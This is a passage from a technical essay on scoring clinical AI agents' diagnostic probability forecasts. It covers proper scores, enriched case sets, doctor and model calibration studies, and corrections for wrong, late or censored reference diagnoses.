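For k = 50 and p = 0.02, the best report is 1/1.98, or 50.5%. The log score has the same optimum. In the five-answer forecast, the reported probability of dissection would rise from 0.02 to 0.505 and that of musculoskeletal pain would fall from 0.45 to 0.23, although the agent's beliefs haven't changed. Lerch and colleagues give the general result that the best report is proportional to the belief multiplied by the weight.

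Weighting thresholds doesn't have this effect because the weights don't depend on what happens to the patient. The hospital accounts for how serious a missed dissection is by choosing low thresholds, and an honest forecast still gets the best expected score at each one.

Reviewing only the patients who had a dissection is an extreme case of the same error. It gives every other patient a weight of zero, so the best forecast is always 100%. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. In their simulation, a deliberately biased forecaster had a far worse log score than an ideal one over all cases (5.90 against 1.22), but a better one on the most extreme 5% of outcomes (1.88 against 2.30). Morbidity and mortality conferences choose cases by outcome in a similar way. An evaluator can safely select patients by forecast instead, for example by reviewing everyone to whom the agent gave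 less than a 1% chance of dissection.

### Finding enough dissections

Evaluators can start by requiring a separate yes/no forecast for each condition that doctors must not miss, and publishing those results separately, so that small differences on common diagnoses can't cancel a large relative error on dissection. Comparing A with B still takes 1,700 patients, but separate forecasts allow a quicker check of B alone. If B's forecast of 0.1% were right, a group of 150 patients would include two or more dissections only about 1% of the time, compared with about 80% at the true risk of 2%. This check can show that B's forecast is too low, but not that A's is better, and it works best as a warning alongside a proper score.

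Pooling patients from several hospitals shortens the wait. A hospital with 400 such patients a year would need more than four years to collect 1,700, while ten such hospitals would need about five months. Every hospital has to use the same settlement rule and the same version of each agent, and run both agents on the same patients.

Evaluators can also build an enriched case set, which includes a higher proportion of dissections than a clinic would see. From the 10,000 patients above, they might take all 200 with a dissection and a random 200 of the 9,800 without. Each sampled patient without a dissection then has to count 49 times. Without this weighting, the set has the same effect as multiplying the loss on dissection cases by 49, and an agent that estimated a 2% risk for every patient would do best by reporting 50%.

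This saves a lot of work when running the agents or reviewing the charts is expensive, but the large weights add noise. Suppose an agent wrongly gives a probability of 0.30 to 98 of the 9,800 patients. The sample will contain two of them on average, but about 13% of the time it will contain none, which hides the false alarms. In their paper on clinical priorities, Flores and colleagues warn of high variance when evaluators adjust for a different disease frequency and for some errors being worse than others. Their adjustment also assumes that patients with the disease look the same in both populations. That holds on average for a random sample from one hospital's records, but it may fail if the dissections come from a surgical registry, where obvious cases are probably over-represented. The weights also can't correct for dissections that nobody confirmed, because they account only for patients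 the evaluators chose to leave out.

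## How well clinicians and AI systems forecast diagnoses

Researchers have tested doctors' probability estimates in two ways. In a survey, they give many doctors the same written case and compare the answers with an estimate from published studies. In a follow-up study, they record a doctor's estimate of the probability that a real patient has a disease and later find out whether the patient had it. Surveys are much cheaper and show whether the typical answer is too high or too low, but only follow-up studies can measure calibration.

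### Doctors' estimates on written cases

In 2021 Daniel Morgan and colleagues published a survey of 553 practitioners in the United States, most of them doctors. The practitioners overestimated the chance of disease before testing in every scenario, and their estimates were still too high after testing. After a positive mammogram, their median estimate for breast cancer was 50%, while the evidence supported 3% to 9%. After a chest X-ray that suggested pneumonia, their median estimate for pneumonia was 95%, while the evidence supported 46% to 65%. A survey of 414 family physicians in Istanbul found an even larger relative error. Their median estimate for breast cancer was 10%, while the evidence supported 0.2%.

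A proper score penalizes an error like that heavily. If 0.2% of such women have breast cancer, a doctor who gives each of them a 10% chance has an expected Brier loss of 0.0116 per patient, nearly six times the 0.0020 expected for a doctor who says 0.2%.

The surveys are less clear evidence of how well doctors forecast in a clinic. The published figure is an average over a group of patients, and a doctor may be picturing her own patients, who may be sicker. A few scenarios also aren't enough to measure resolution. A doctor who doubles every risk can still rank her patients correctly, but a survey that asks every doctor about the same patient can't detect this.

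In 2023 Adam Rodman and colleagues gave GPT-4 five of the same cases and compared its estimates with those of the 553 practitioners. GPT-4 had smaller errors before testing and after a negative result in all five cases. After a positive result it was more accurate than the practitioners in two cases, about as accurate in two and less accurate in one. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the practitioners' estimates were so poor that they were easy to beat.

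Models that are better at diagnosis haven't always estimated probabilities more accurately. Bao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Brodeur and colleagues in which OpenAI's o1-preview model outperformed physicians on a range of reasoning tasks, including second opinions on 76 emergency room cases. In an early version of that study, the model wrote better differentials than GPT-4 but was no better at estimating probabilities.

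### Doctors' forecasts for real patients

In a classic 1981 follow-up study, Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead had nine physicians estimate the probability of pneumonia in 1,531 patients who came to a clinic with a cough. When the physicians put the probability near 90%, only about a fifth of the patients had pneumonia. The physicians were seeing patients in the ordinary way, so an artificial scenario can't explain the gap.

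One possible explanation is that the physicians were not reporting what they believed. A doctor who would much rather order an unnecessary X-ray than miss a pneumonia may say "90%" because she has decided to order the X-ray. That may be good medicine, but a proper score would penalize the inflated probability.

In a more recent study, Bao and colleagues tested forecasts of death rather than diagnosis. They gave three intensive care clinicians the records of 72 patients, as these stood eight hours after arrival in the emergency department, and asked for the probability that each patient would die within 30 and 90 days. Death is a convenient outcome to test because it needs hardly any settlement rule. The researchers scored the answers by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher forecast probability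 of death than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| | AUROC at 30 days | AUROC at 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| The three clinicians | 0.88 to 0.93 | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Decision2Care | 0.90 | 0.84 |

Decision2Care did roughly as well as the clinicians after reading about half of the available records. The clinicians had all of them, a median of 124 per patient. The researchers had deliberately picked many cases that Decision2Care got wrong, 33 of the 72, and had to weight the results to represent the full group. The weights were so uneven that the sample provided only about as much information as 15 equally weighted patients, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

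AUROC also depends only on the order of the probabilities, so it can't show whether the clinicians' figures were too high or too low.

### Diagnostic Forecasting

Diagnostic Forecasting is the student exercise that most resembles the scheme for clinical agents, although it uses written cases. A student reads a short case, assigns a probability to each condition on a differential, then orders tests and picks a final diagnosis. The software compares the probabilities with the correct diagnosis and returns a Brier score, which is a proper score. The developers tried the exercise on senior medical students and compared the scores with other measures of the students' ability.

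Students with better Brier scores made more accurate final diagnoses and did better on the National Board of Medical Examiners subject exams, which test medical knowledge. For diagnostic accuracy, the 95% confidence interval on the relationship ran from −4.4 to −0.44, which is negative because lower Brier scores are better. One end of the interval is ten times the other, so there is some evidence that the relationship exists but very little about how strong it is.

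The Brier scores did not correlate with the students' grades on their hospital rotations or with their results in a structured exam of clinical skills. Forecasting on paper may have little to do with looking after patients, or those grades may mostly measure other things, such as how a student talks to patients and gets on with the team, and the pilot can't show which explanation is right.

The more serious problem for anyone who wants to grade individuals is that reliability was low. A student's score on one case said little about the same student's score on another. Averaging over more cases helps, and a standard formula gives the number needed. If scores on any two cases have a correlation of r, the average over n cases has a reliability of

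nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If students' scores on different cases have a correlation of 0.10, a student would have to do 36 cases to reach a reliability of 0.80, a common minimum for grading individuals. Some of this noise is unavoidable, since even a correct probability gets a bad score in some cases. Clinical agents' scores are noisy too, but running an agent on a thousand cases is much easier than having a student do 36.

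### Decision2Care on 546 hospital admissions

The fullest record of how an AI system's differential changes during a work-up comes from Decision2Care. Bao and colleagues ran it on 546 emergency admissions to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, drawn from a public database of de-identified records. They started with 873 admissions for 12 diseases and excluded those in which the patient's history revealed the diagnosis. The agent started with the history and chose what to check next, such as the physical examination, blood tests or scans, and the software supplied the findings already on file. The researchers ran each case five times and recorded the differential before the first action and after every later one.

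The main model behind the agent is Jev, a commercial product of TypeSafe AI that assigns probabilities to listed options and writes no text. The agent's final diagnosis was right in 86.5% of cases. With two other models, which the researchers ran on their own hardware, it was right in 85.9% and 87.2%, so the result doesn't depend on Jev. Accuracy varied more for some individual diagnoses. The agent diagnosed 69.2% of heart attacks correctly with Jev, against 90.8% and 84.6% with the other two models. For pulmonary embolism, it was right in 92.0% of cases with Jev, against 86.7% and 70.7%. Only 13 patients had heart attacks and 15 had embolisms, so these differences could be due to chance.

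In an earlier study, four physicians correctly diagnosed 77.6% of 290 admissions from a closely related set. Decision2Care would have scored 84.6% on the same mix of diseases. The two groups of admissions were not identical, however, and the physicians had to get the history from a simulated patient instructed to reveal little of what had happened in the emergency department. The physicians gave diagnoses rather than probabilities, so their forecasts cannot be compared with the agent's.

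### Working out limits on the Brier score

The mean probability of the true disease was 0.68 on the history alone and 0.91 after the work-up. Bao and colleagues don't convert the differentials into Brier or log scores, but the two means are enough to calculate the worst possible Brier score at each stage.

If the agent gives the true disease a probability of p, that disease adds (1 − p)² to the multi-class Brier score. The other answers share the remaining 1 − p, so the squares of their probabilities add up to at most (1 − p)². The patient's score is therefore at most 2(1 − p)², which can't exceed 2(1 − p). After the work-up, 1 − p averages 0.09, so the average Brier score is at most about 0.18. With the history alone, it is at most 0.64.

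A forecaster who knew only how common each disease was among the 546 admissions would have a Brier score of 0.83. The agent's skill over these base rates was therefore at least 23% before any tests and at least 78% after them, and probably much higher in both cases. The log score has no such limit, because a single probability of zero for the true disease would make it infinite while barely changing the mean probability of 0.91.

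These results are good, but there are several reasons not to expect them in a clinic. The histories in 164 of the 546 admissions described part of the patient's stay in the emergency department, so "history alone" sometimes included more than a patient could have said on arrival. Half of the patients had appendicitis or cholecystitis, which a scan can usually confirm or rule out. Some of the diseases that doctors most fear missing were rare among these patients. Only seven had a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), and the agent's final diagnosis was right for three of them. It was also right for fewer than half of the 21 patients with pneumonia.

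### The answer that was never right

Every patient in the test had one of the 12 diseases, so "other" was always wrong. It was also the agent's most common mistake at the start, when the agent had only the patient's history. At that stage, the agent favoured "other" in 17.3% of runs, another disease of the same organ system in 10.5%, and a disease of a different organ system in 0.7%.

In an ordinary emergency department, many people with abdominal pain have none of the 12 diseases, and some go home without a diagnosis. An agent that leaned towards "other" based on the history alone would often be correct in that setting. The test therefore penalized some forecasts that might have been sensible, and it would have rewarded an agent that never used "other". These data can't show whether Decision2Care assigns "other" the right probability. To test that, evaluators would have to include patients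 who had the same symptoms but a diagnosis outside the 12.

In one of the published work-ups, a patient with multiple sclerosis had a severe headache, and the agent first gave subarachnoid haemorrhage a probability of 0.79. After a normal CT scan of the head, "other" had the highest probability. The probability of meningitis fell from 0.43 to 0.12 after an MRI scan showed no sign of inflammation in the membranes around the brain. It rose to 0.76 after tests of the spinal fluid's chemistry, and the patient did have meningitis.

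The MRI result was evidence against meningitis, so the fall to 0.12 was reasonable even though the patient turned out to have meningitis. A forecaster who updates correctly will sometimes move away from the truth. Penalizing every step in the wrong direction would teach the agent to ignore such results, which is another reason to judge updates over many patients.

### Which findings changed the forecast

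Bao and colleagues had the agent's differential after every step, so they could measure how much each kind of evidence changed it. A CT report raised the agent's probability for the true disease by 0.21 on average, an ultrasound report by 0.11, a set of laboratory results by 0.05 and the physical examination by 0.04. The largest increases mostly came from tests that guidelines recommend. Tests for the pancreatic enzymes lipase and amylase raised the probability of pancreatitis by 0.42 in patients who had it, and troponin tests raised the probability of a heart attack by 0.30.

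In 1,009 of the 2,730 runs, at least one step raised the probability of the true disease by 0.20 or more. The largest increase came at a guideline test in 75.3% of those runs, whereas an action picked at random from the same case would be a guideline test about 30% of the time. In each pass through the 546 cases, new evidence changed the agent's top-ranked disease from wrong to right in about 124 cases and from right to wrong in only 4.

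To see whether the final diagnosis depended on a particular source of information, the researchers removed one source at a time from the completed charts and asked for the diagnosis again. A rise in probability after a test doesn't prove that the final diagnosis depended on that test, since other findings might have been enough.

| Source removed | Cases that had it | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
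|---|---|---|
| CT reports | 303 | −24.4 |
| Ultrasound reports | 146 | −16.4 |
| Lipase and amylase | 152 | −9.9 |
| Lipase and amylase, pancreatitis only | 37 | −54.1 |

Removing the routine blood tests, the physical examination or the vital signs changed accuracy by 1.3 points or less. For pancreatitis, removing any source other than the enzymes made no difference. This pattern is sensible, because a tender abdomen adds little once a CT report has described an inflamed appendix. The examination could still matter a great deal earlier, when the agent is deciding whether to order the scan, so these results don't show that the agent ignores it.

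The pattern also shows whose judgment the final forecast contains. The agent reads the radiologist's report and never sees the images, so part of its 0.91 is the radiologist's skill. The obvious control is a simple forecaster that reads only the imaging report, like the triage-note check described earlier. The agent's worst mistakes suggest that it can lean on these reports too heavily. In four cases it was wrong despite a confidence of at least 0.70, and each time a single imaging report had raised its confidence from below 0.50. When the researchers removed the report, the agent got three of the four right. (The recorded diagnosis in one of the four is itself open to dispute.)

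### Confidence that falls too slowly

The confidence figures are the agent's answers to the separate question of whether its final diagnosis was right. In the first run, they had an AUROC of 0.831, so a right diagnosis had higher confidence than a wrong one about 83% of the time. Bao and colleagues compared this with MIRA-v2, an agent that writes out its reasoning as text, and measured its confidence by repeating each work-up five times and checking how well the answers agreed. MIRA-v2's AUROC was 0.827 to 0.870, depending on the language model, but this method took far more computation.

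The confidence figures were much too low as probabilities. They averaged 0.65, while 86.5% of the diagnoses were right. In the published counts for the first run, 118 of the 121 diagnoses with a confidence of at least 0.70 but below 0.80 were correct, or 97.5%. The average shortfall of 0.215 alone adds at least 0.215², or 0.046, to the Brier score for these confidence figures. For comparison, assigning 0.865 to every diagnosis would give a total Brier score of 0.117.

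Two further experiments show why a hospital's attempt to correct underconfidence by adjusting the figures upwards could go wrong. In one, the researchers withheld the patient's history. In the other, they replaced the results that would confirm the disease with normal ones, so a patient with pancreatitis appeared to have normal enzymes and a normal scan.

| Chart | Diagnoses correct | Mean confidence | AUROC |
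|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 86.5% | 0.650 | 0.834 |
| History withheld | 59.4% | 0.538 | 0.910 |
| Confirming results made normal | 22.2% | 0.379 | 0.569 |

Confidence fell each time, as it should, but accuracy fell more. The agent was underconfident by 21 percentage points on the ordinary charts and by 6 points without the history, but overconfident by 16 points with misleading results. A correction fitted to the ordinary charts would raise confidence in the last row too, making the overconfidence there worse. Confidence in that row hardly separated right diagnoses from wrong ones (AUROC 0.569).

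The last experiment is deliberately unfair, because few patients with pancreatitis have entirely normal results and no doctor would do well on such charts. But some hospital patients do get false-negative results, and a well-calibrated confidence figure is most useful for them. Any recalibration should therefore be tested on cases with missing or misleading results as well as on typical ones.

### Proper scores on benchmark cases

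Ling computed proper scores for an AI system's differentials, and the results were far worse. The cases came from benchmarks rather than hospital records. The calibration check used 120 points in these cases: 40 at the patient's first presentation, 40 after three requests chosen by the model, and 40 after three facts chosen with knowledge of the whole case. At each point, the model divided its probability among a fixed list of candidate diagnoses for that case.

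| | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.872 | 3.631 |
| Equal probability for every option | 0.889 to 0.923 | 2.20 to 2.56 |

The second row is calculated arithmetically, and its range covers lists of 9 to 13 options. Compared with a forecaster who knew no medicine and split the probability equally among the options, the model did slightly better on the Brier score and much worse on the log score.

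The difference probably arose because the model sometimes gave the true diagnosis a probability of zero. Ling scored these zeros as one in a million, which gives a log score of 13.8. If 13 of the 120 forecasts were such misses and the others averaged 2.4, the overall average would be 3.6. Ling notes that zeros materially affected a related measure, and that changing the one-in-a-million floor changed some averages considerably. The log score of 3.631 therefore partly reflects the choice of floor, but giving the true diagnosis a probability of zero is a serious mistake whatever the floor is.

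The calibration error was 0.135, about half the figure for *Aletheia*. It compares the probability the model gave its top-ranked diagnosis with how often that diagnosis was right, so it doesn't measure how the model spread the rest of its probability. Publishing calibration error without a proper score can therefore mislead readers, who might think from this number alone that the forecasts were reasonable.

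These figures and the earlier comparison of 33.1% with 73.5% probably describe DeepSeek V3.2, but the paper is inconsistent about which model was tested. According to the main text, GPT-5.5 ran the main experiments. According to the more detailed appendix, DeepSeek V3.2 gathered the evidence and made the diagnoses, and GPT-5.5 marked them. The appendix is probably right, because the main result of 33.1% is closer to DeepSeek's score when Ling ran several models on the same 59 cases. After three requests, DeepSeek was correct in 35.6% of those cases and GPT-5.5 in 47.5%. GPT-5.5 also had a smaller gap on the shared cases, from 47.5% to 66.1%.

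### Moving a lot without getting closer

Ling also tracked the probability assigned to the true diagnosis as evidence came in. It rose by an average of 0.075 over the model's first three requests, and by 0.298 when the model instead received three facts it had picked from the completed case. After 12 requests, the total gain was about 0.21, still less than the gain from those three facts.

Part of the problem was that many of the model's requests returned no new facts. Of 1,086 requests, 58.7% produced a new fact, 25.3% repeated one the model already had, and 16.0% matched nothing in the case. This was partly due to errors in the simulator, which once answered a request for a blood count with a blood pressure reading. Even useful evidence didn't always help. On 38 occasions, the model had the wrong diagnosis and its next request returned the fact it would later rank as most useful. In 15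 of these, its diagnosis was still wrong afterwards.

A differential can change a great deal without improving, as it did for a 60-year-old man who had been breathless for a year. He had silicosis, a lung disease caused by breathing in silica dust. The model's first three requests revealed that he had no recent fever, chest pain, wheeze or cough, and that exertion made him worse. Its probabilities changed by 0.855 on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap), but the probability of silicosis fell by 0.05. With three better facts, his long exposure to silica and two typical X-ray findings, the probabilities changed slightly less, by 0.759, and the probability of silicosis rose by 0.85. A reviewer who judged the model only by how much it revised its differential would have rated the first sequence higher.

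Much of the change in the model's probabilities may not have been a response to evidence. Across all the cases, the model's own first three requests changed its probabilities by an average of 0.531 on the same scale. When Ling asked for the probabilities again with identical evidence, they still changed by 0.37 to 0.45, and the top-ranked diagnosis stayed the same 47.1% to 62.5% of the time, compared with 75.4% in the earlier check. A single set of probabilities from this model is therefore weak evidence of how it responded to one result in one patient.

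This kind of noise also makes the score worse. If a model's yes/no forecasts for a patient vary randomly around an average, the expected Brier loss is the loss from the average plus the variance of the forecasts. A model that forecasts 0.10 half the time and 0.30 the other half has an expected loss 0.01 higher per patient than one that always forecasts 0.20. This increase equals the benefit of the charts in the earlier embolism example. Averaging four independent forecasts would cut it to 0.0025.

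Decision2Care was more consistent than Ling's model. Its accuracy stayed between 85.9% and 87.0% over five runs, and it gave the same final diagnosis all five times in 451 of the 546 cases. This difference should not be credited to the agent's design alone, because Decision2Care was choosing among common emergencies, usually with the scan report available, whereas Ling's model was often partway through a harder case with two or three facts. No one has yet published Brier scores for both on the same patients.

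## Confirmed diagnoses that are wrong or late

Every score so far relies on a confirmed diagnosis that is correct and arrives in time, and hospitals can't guarantee either. A radiologist can miss a clot, a clerk can enter the wrong code, and doctors may need a year to find a cancer. An agent that forecast the patient's disease honestly can then get a bad score.

### Where a confirmed diagnosis comes from

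Evaluators have six main sources to choose from, and none is accurate, quick and available for every patient.

| Source | Accuracy | Speed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology (tissue under a microscope) | Usually the best evidence for cancer, though a needle can miss the tumour | Days | Patients who had a biopsy or an operation |
| Imaging | Depends on the disease, the scan and the radiologist | Hours | Patients whose doctor ordered the scan |
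| Discharge codes | Varies widely between diseases | Days to weeks | Nearly everyone admitted |
| Expert panel | Can correct the ward's errors, but experts disagree | Weeks | As many patients as the evaluators can pay for |
| Follow-up | Good for diseases that get worse if untreated | Weeks to years | Patients whom someone can trace |
| Autopsy | Usually the final word on what the body shows | After death | A small share of those who die |

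Discharge codes are convenient because they already exist. Henriksen, Nielsen and colleagues (2014), in *How Well Do Discharge Diagnoses Identify Hospitalised Patients with Community-Acquired Infections?*, checked such codes by reviewing 5,977 emergency patients by hand, which they describe as time-consuming and expensive. Whether codes are accurate enough depends on the disease. *Validity and reliability International Classification of Diseases-10 codes*, a systematic review of injury codes, found that on average 74.9% of patients with a code had the injury it named (range 58.6% to 96.5%), and 80.2% of patients without the code did not have the injury.

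*The predictive value of ICD-10 diagnostic coding* reports a better result from Denmark, where more than 90% of codes were correct for almost all of 19 serious conditions. But the researchers checked each code against the discharge summary or medical record, so a wrong diagnosis would have counted as correct if the hospital had coded it as written. Codes can also be wrong because a test result arrived late. *Evaluation of the accuracy of diagnostic coding for influenza* compared influenza codes with laboratory tests and found that coding was more accurate when the result was available before the patient went home.

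Autopsies show how often doctors' diagnoses were wrong. Researchers usually classify the discrepancies using the scheme in *The medical autopsy as quality assurance tool in clinical medicine*. A class I error is a major missed diagnosis that would have changed treatment and might have affected survival, while a class II error is one that would not have changed treatment. *Major discrepancy between clinical and autopsy diagnosis* found a major discrepancy in 19.1% of 267 records at a South African centre, and 88% of these were class I. *Post-surgical Autopsy Findings*, a review, reports rates of up to 30% for major discrepancies after surgery, including missed embolisms. *Concordance between clinical diagnoses and autopsies anatomopathological findings* found major discrepancies in 47 of 82 cases (57.3%) at another university hospital.

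These figures cover only people who died and had an autopsy, so they don't give the error rate for hospital patients in general. The German autopsy rate fell from almost 60% in the 1960s to about 10% in 2000–2003, according to *Discrepancies between clinical diagnosis and hospital autopsy*. *Who Is at Risk for Diagnostic Discrepancies?* (Wittschieber, Klauschen and colleagues, 2012) puts the average in Western countries below 5%, so an evaluator who relied on autopsies would have very few patients to score.

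### The bleeding after the gallbladder operation

Even an accurate source can give the wrong answer if the question is unclear. One of Decision2Care's four confident errors involved a patient who had a CT scan the day after surgeons removed the gallbladder. The scan report described a haematoma (a collection of blood), and the agent's final diagnosis was haemoperitoneum (blood in the abdominal cavity). The recorded diagnosis was the cholecystitis that had led to the operation, so Bao and colleagues counted the agent as wrong.

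The question was about the admission's principal diagnosis, which American hospitals define as the condition that investigation shows was mainly responsible for the admission. If the operation took place during the same stay, the right answer is cholecystitis, because the surgery caused the bleeding after the patient was admitted. If the patient had gone home after surgery and come back in pain, the right answer would be the bleeding.

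The agent's answer does fit what was wrong with the patient on the day of the scan, which is what a surgeon on the ward would have wanted to know. The agent's confidence was 0.70 or more, so its Brier loss is at least 0.49 if the forecast is scored against cholecystitis and at most 0.09 if it is scored against the bleeding. Locking the forecast when the patient arrived would have avoided the confusion, because the agent could not have read a scan taken after the operation.

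Most of the agent's other errors on cholecystitis were codes for gallstones without cholecystitis (103 of 144 wrong answers over the five runs). A pathologist who examines the removed gallbladder can often tell whether it was inflamed, so after surgery a settlement rule should use the pathology report rather than the discharge code.

### Panels of doctors and panels of models

When no single test can settle a diagnosis, evaluators can ask a panel of specialists. *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could take over part of this work. Pairs of internal medicine physicians or paediatricians reviewed 300 South African hospital cases and agreed on a diagnosis, a differential and their reasoning. The physicians disagreed with the ward's diagnosis in 137 cases. This 46% is not an estimate of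 how often ward diagnoses are wrong, because the researchers had picked 54% of the cases for review after every AI model they tested did badly when marked against the ward's diagnosis.

The panels then marked 330 diagnoses made by ward doctors and AI models, scoring the diagnosis, differential, reasoning and risk to the patient from 1 to 5. A "jury" of three models from 2025 (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) marked 3,334 diagnoses on the same scales. The jury's marks were systematically lower than the panels', and the two agreed least about differentials. After the researchers adjusted the jury's marks to bring them in line with the panels', the jury agreed with the panels at least as well as a second group of doctors did on the 30 diagnoses that both groups had marked.

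A marker makes a severe error when it rates a diagnosis as much safer than the panel did, and the panel had judged that diagnosis potentially harmful. The jury made this error in 4.2% of the cases the panel judged potentially harmful, and the second group of doctors in 16.7%, but the doctors' figure comes from at most two errors. The models also tended to make the same mistakes as each other. In eight cases at least one model made a severe error, and in five of these a majority did. The panel was not always right when the jury disagreed with it. In one case it had marked a diagnosis as dangerous for leaving out tuberculosis, which was on the list.

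The jury saw the panel's diagnosis and reasoning when it marked. The study therefore supports using models to compare an answer with a confirmed diagnosis, but it doesn't test whether models could establish that diagnosis. The comparison is fairly easy anyway if the forecast uses a fixed list.

### What a faulty reference rewards

Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients with chest pain (2%) have an aortic dissection. The evaluators score the forecasts against a reference diagnosis with a sensitivity of 80%, so it records 80% of real dissections, and a specificity of 98%, so it wrongly records a dissection in 2% of patients without one. It will record 160 of the 200 real dissections and 196 false ones among the other 9,800 patients. That makes 356 recorded dissections, or 3.56% of patients, and more than half are false.

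When a proper score is settled on these records, an agent gets the best expected score by reporting 3.56%. An honest agent that reports 2% has an expected Brier loss higher by (0.0356 − 0.02)² = 0.00024. The scoring rule is still proper for forecasts of the recorded diagnosis, but the doctor needs to know what the patient has.

For any true risk p, the best report is

0.80p + 0.02(1 − p) = 0.02 + 0.78p

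An agent that is certain a patient has a dissection gets its best expected score by reporting 0.80, and one that is certain the patient doesn't have one gets it by reporting 0.02. Scoring against the records favours forecasts that are too high when the risk is below about 9%, and too low when it is above that. An untrained agent has no reason to shift its forecasts this way, but developers who train it on the records will push it towards these numbers, as will a hospital that adjusts the agent's forecasts to match the records.

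### Correcting the score

If evaluators know the sensitivity and specificity, they can remove the distortion. Liu, Wang and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, adapt a method from machine learning with mislabelled data. Let L₁ be the ordinary loss if the patient has the disease and L₀ the loss if not. The corrected losses are

disease recorded: (specificity × L₁ − (1 − sensitivity) × L₀) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

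no disease recorded: (sensitivity × L₀ − (1 − specificity) × L₁) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For a forecast of 0.02, L₁ is 0.9604 and L₀ is 0.0004. The corrected loss is 1.2066 if the reference records a dissection and −0.0242 if it doesn't. Patients who have a dissection get the first loss 80% of the time and the second 20%, which averages 0.9604. For patients without one, the average is 0.0004. These averages equal L₁ and L₀ even though one of the corrected losses is negative. The expected corrected loss is therefore the same as it would be with a perfect reference, and honest forecasts again have the lowest expected loss.

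The correction makes scores noisier. With the error rates above, corrected scores have about 2.9 times the variance of scores from a perfect reference. The earlier comparison between agents that reported 2% and 0.1% for dissection needed about 1,700 patients, and with this reference it would need about 4,900. The variance grows without limit as the sum of sensitivity and specificity approaches one, where the denominator is zero and the reference contains no information about the disease.

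Liu and colleagues also require the reference's errors to be independent of the agent's information, given the true diagnosis. Medical records often violate this condition. Suppose a radiologist misses a dissection, the agent reads the report and gives dissection a probability of 0.001, and the hospital codes the case from the same report. The agent's corrected loss is −0.026, but its loss against the true diagnosis would be 0.998. No choice of sensitivity and specificity fixes this, so the reference should rely as little as possible on reports that the agent has read.

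### When nobody knows the error rates

Using the wrong error rates distorts the corrected score again. In the dissection example, the true specificity is 98% and the best report is 2%. If the evaluators believe the specificity is 99%, the best report rises to 3.2%. If they believe it is 96%, the best report falls to zero. Errors in sensitivity matter much less when the disease is rare. Estimating sensitivity at 70% instead of 80% raises the best report only from 2% to 2.3%.

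Published figures for discharge codes often don't help, because they give the share of coded patients who have the disease. That share depends on how common the disease is and doesn't show how many cases the codes missed. It is better to have specialists review a random sample of the evaluation's own patients. Estimating a specificity of 98% to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 patients without the disease.

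Liu and colleagues show that, under stricter assumptions, evaluators can work out the error rates without knowing the true outcomes. Suppose three doctors read every chart independently, each with the sensitivity and specificity above. Each doctor will report a dissection in 3.56% of patients, any two will both report one in 1.32%, and all three will in 1.02%. If the evaluator knows whether more or less than half the patients have the disease, only one combination of disease rate, sensitivity and specificity fits all three percentages. Liu and colleagues used other forecasters' predictions in place of the doctors. On 14 sets of human forecasts, their method estimated forecasters' true accuracy better than earlier methods that also didn't use outcomes.

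The method fails if the doctors share their mistakes. If all three repeat the radiologist's report, the share of patients in whom a dissection is reported will be 3.56% for any one doctor, any two together and all three together. The equations then give an error rate of zero for the reference and a disease rate of 3.56%. A jury of language models would be risky for the same reason, because Rouillard and colleagues found that the models shared many of their severe errors. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that tried surrogate scoring on forecasts of whether published studies would replicate. According to the paper, the remaining challenge is to find a stand-in for the truth with known error rates. When evaluators can't get those rates, they should report scores under several plausible values and see whether the ranking of the agents changes.

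### Cancer confirmed after the deadline

A late diagnosis affects the scores in much the same way as a missed one. Suppose 100 patients have unexplained weight loss and 10 of them have cancer. Doctors confirm six of the cancers within 90 days and four later. If evaluators score the forecasts on day 90 and count everyone else as free of cancer, a forecast of 6% scores best, although the true risk is 10%.

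Leaving out the unsettled patients can be worse. If doctors have ruled out cancer in 30 of the other 90 patients by day 90, then 6 of the 36 settled patients have it, and reporting a 17% chance of cancer scores best.

One remedy is to wait longer before scoring. A year might be enough to catch nearly all the cancers that were present at the start, and evaluators should follow every patient for the same length of time. Another remedy is to change the question to whether doctors will diagnose cancer by day 90. The honest forecast is then 6%, and evaluators can score it on day 91. But that number depends on how quickly the clinic works as well as on the patient's disease, and a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy needs the probability that the patient has cancer, which is 10%.

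An agent can forecast both whether and when a diagnosis will be confirmed by giving a probability for each period. Bao and colleagues did this for deaths, asking for the probability that a patient would die within 7 days, on days 8–30 or on days 31–90, or would survive all 90. For cancer, the agent might give 2% to a diagnosis by day 30, 4% to days 31–90, 4% to the rest of the year and 90% to no diagnosis within a year. The probability of a diagnosis is then 2% by day 30, 6% by day 90 and 10% by the end of the year. Evaluators can publish a proper score as each date passes, and the early scores also test the agent's forecast of the delay before diagnosis.

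### Patients who leave before the horizon

Some patients move away or change hospitals before the horizon, so nobody learns whether they got a diagnosis, which statisticians call censoring. Bao and colleagues left such patients out when they tested death forecasts on records from Stanford Health Care. Of 590 patients with pulmonary embolism, 48 had unknown status at 90 days. A death counted whenever it was on record, but survival counted only if someone had seen the patient after day 90, so the study excluded only patients not known to have died. Of the remaining 542 patients, 65 died, a rate of 12.0%. If all 48 excluded patients survived, the true rate was 11.0%.

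Erika Graf and colleagues published the standard correction for the Brier score in 1999. It uses inverse-probability weighting, which gives more weight to patients whose known outcomes were less likely to be known. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 6% chance of a cancer diagnosis by day 90. Doctors diagnose 20 by day 30. On that day, a quarter of the other 980 leave the area for reasons unrelated to their health. Those who stay had a 3/4 chance of staying, so each counts as 4/3 of a patient.

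| Patients | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed by day 30 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Left on day 30 without a diagnosis | 245 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagnosed on days 31–90 | 30 | 4/3 | 40 |
| No diagnosis by day 90 | 705 | 4/3 | 940 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 1,000 |

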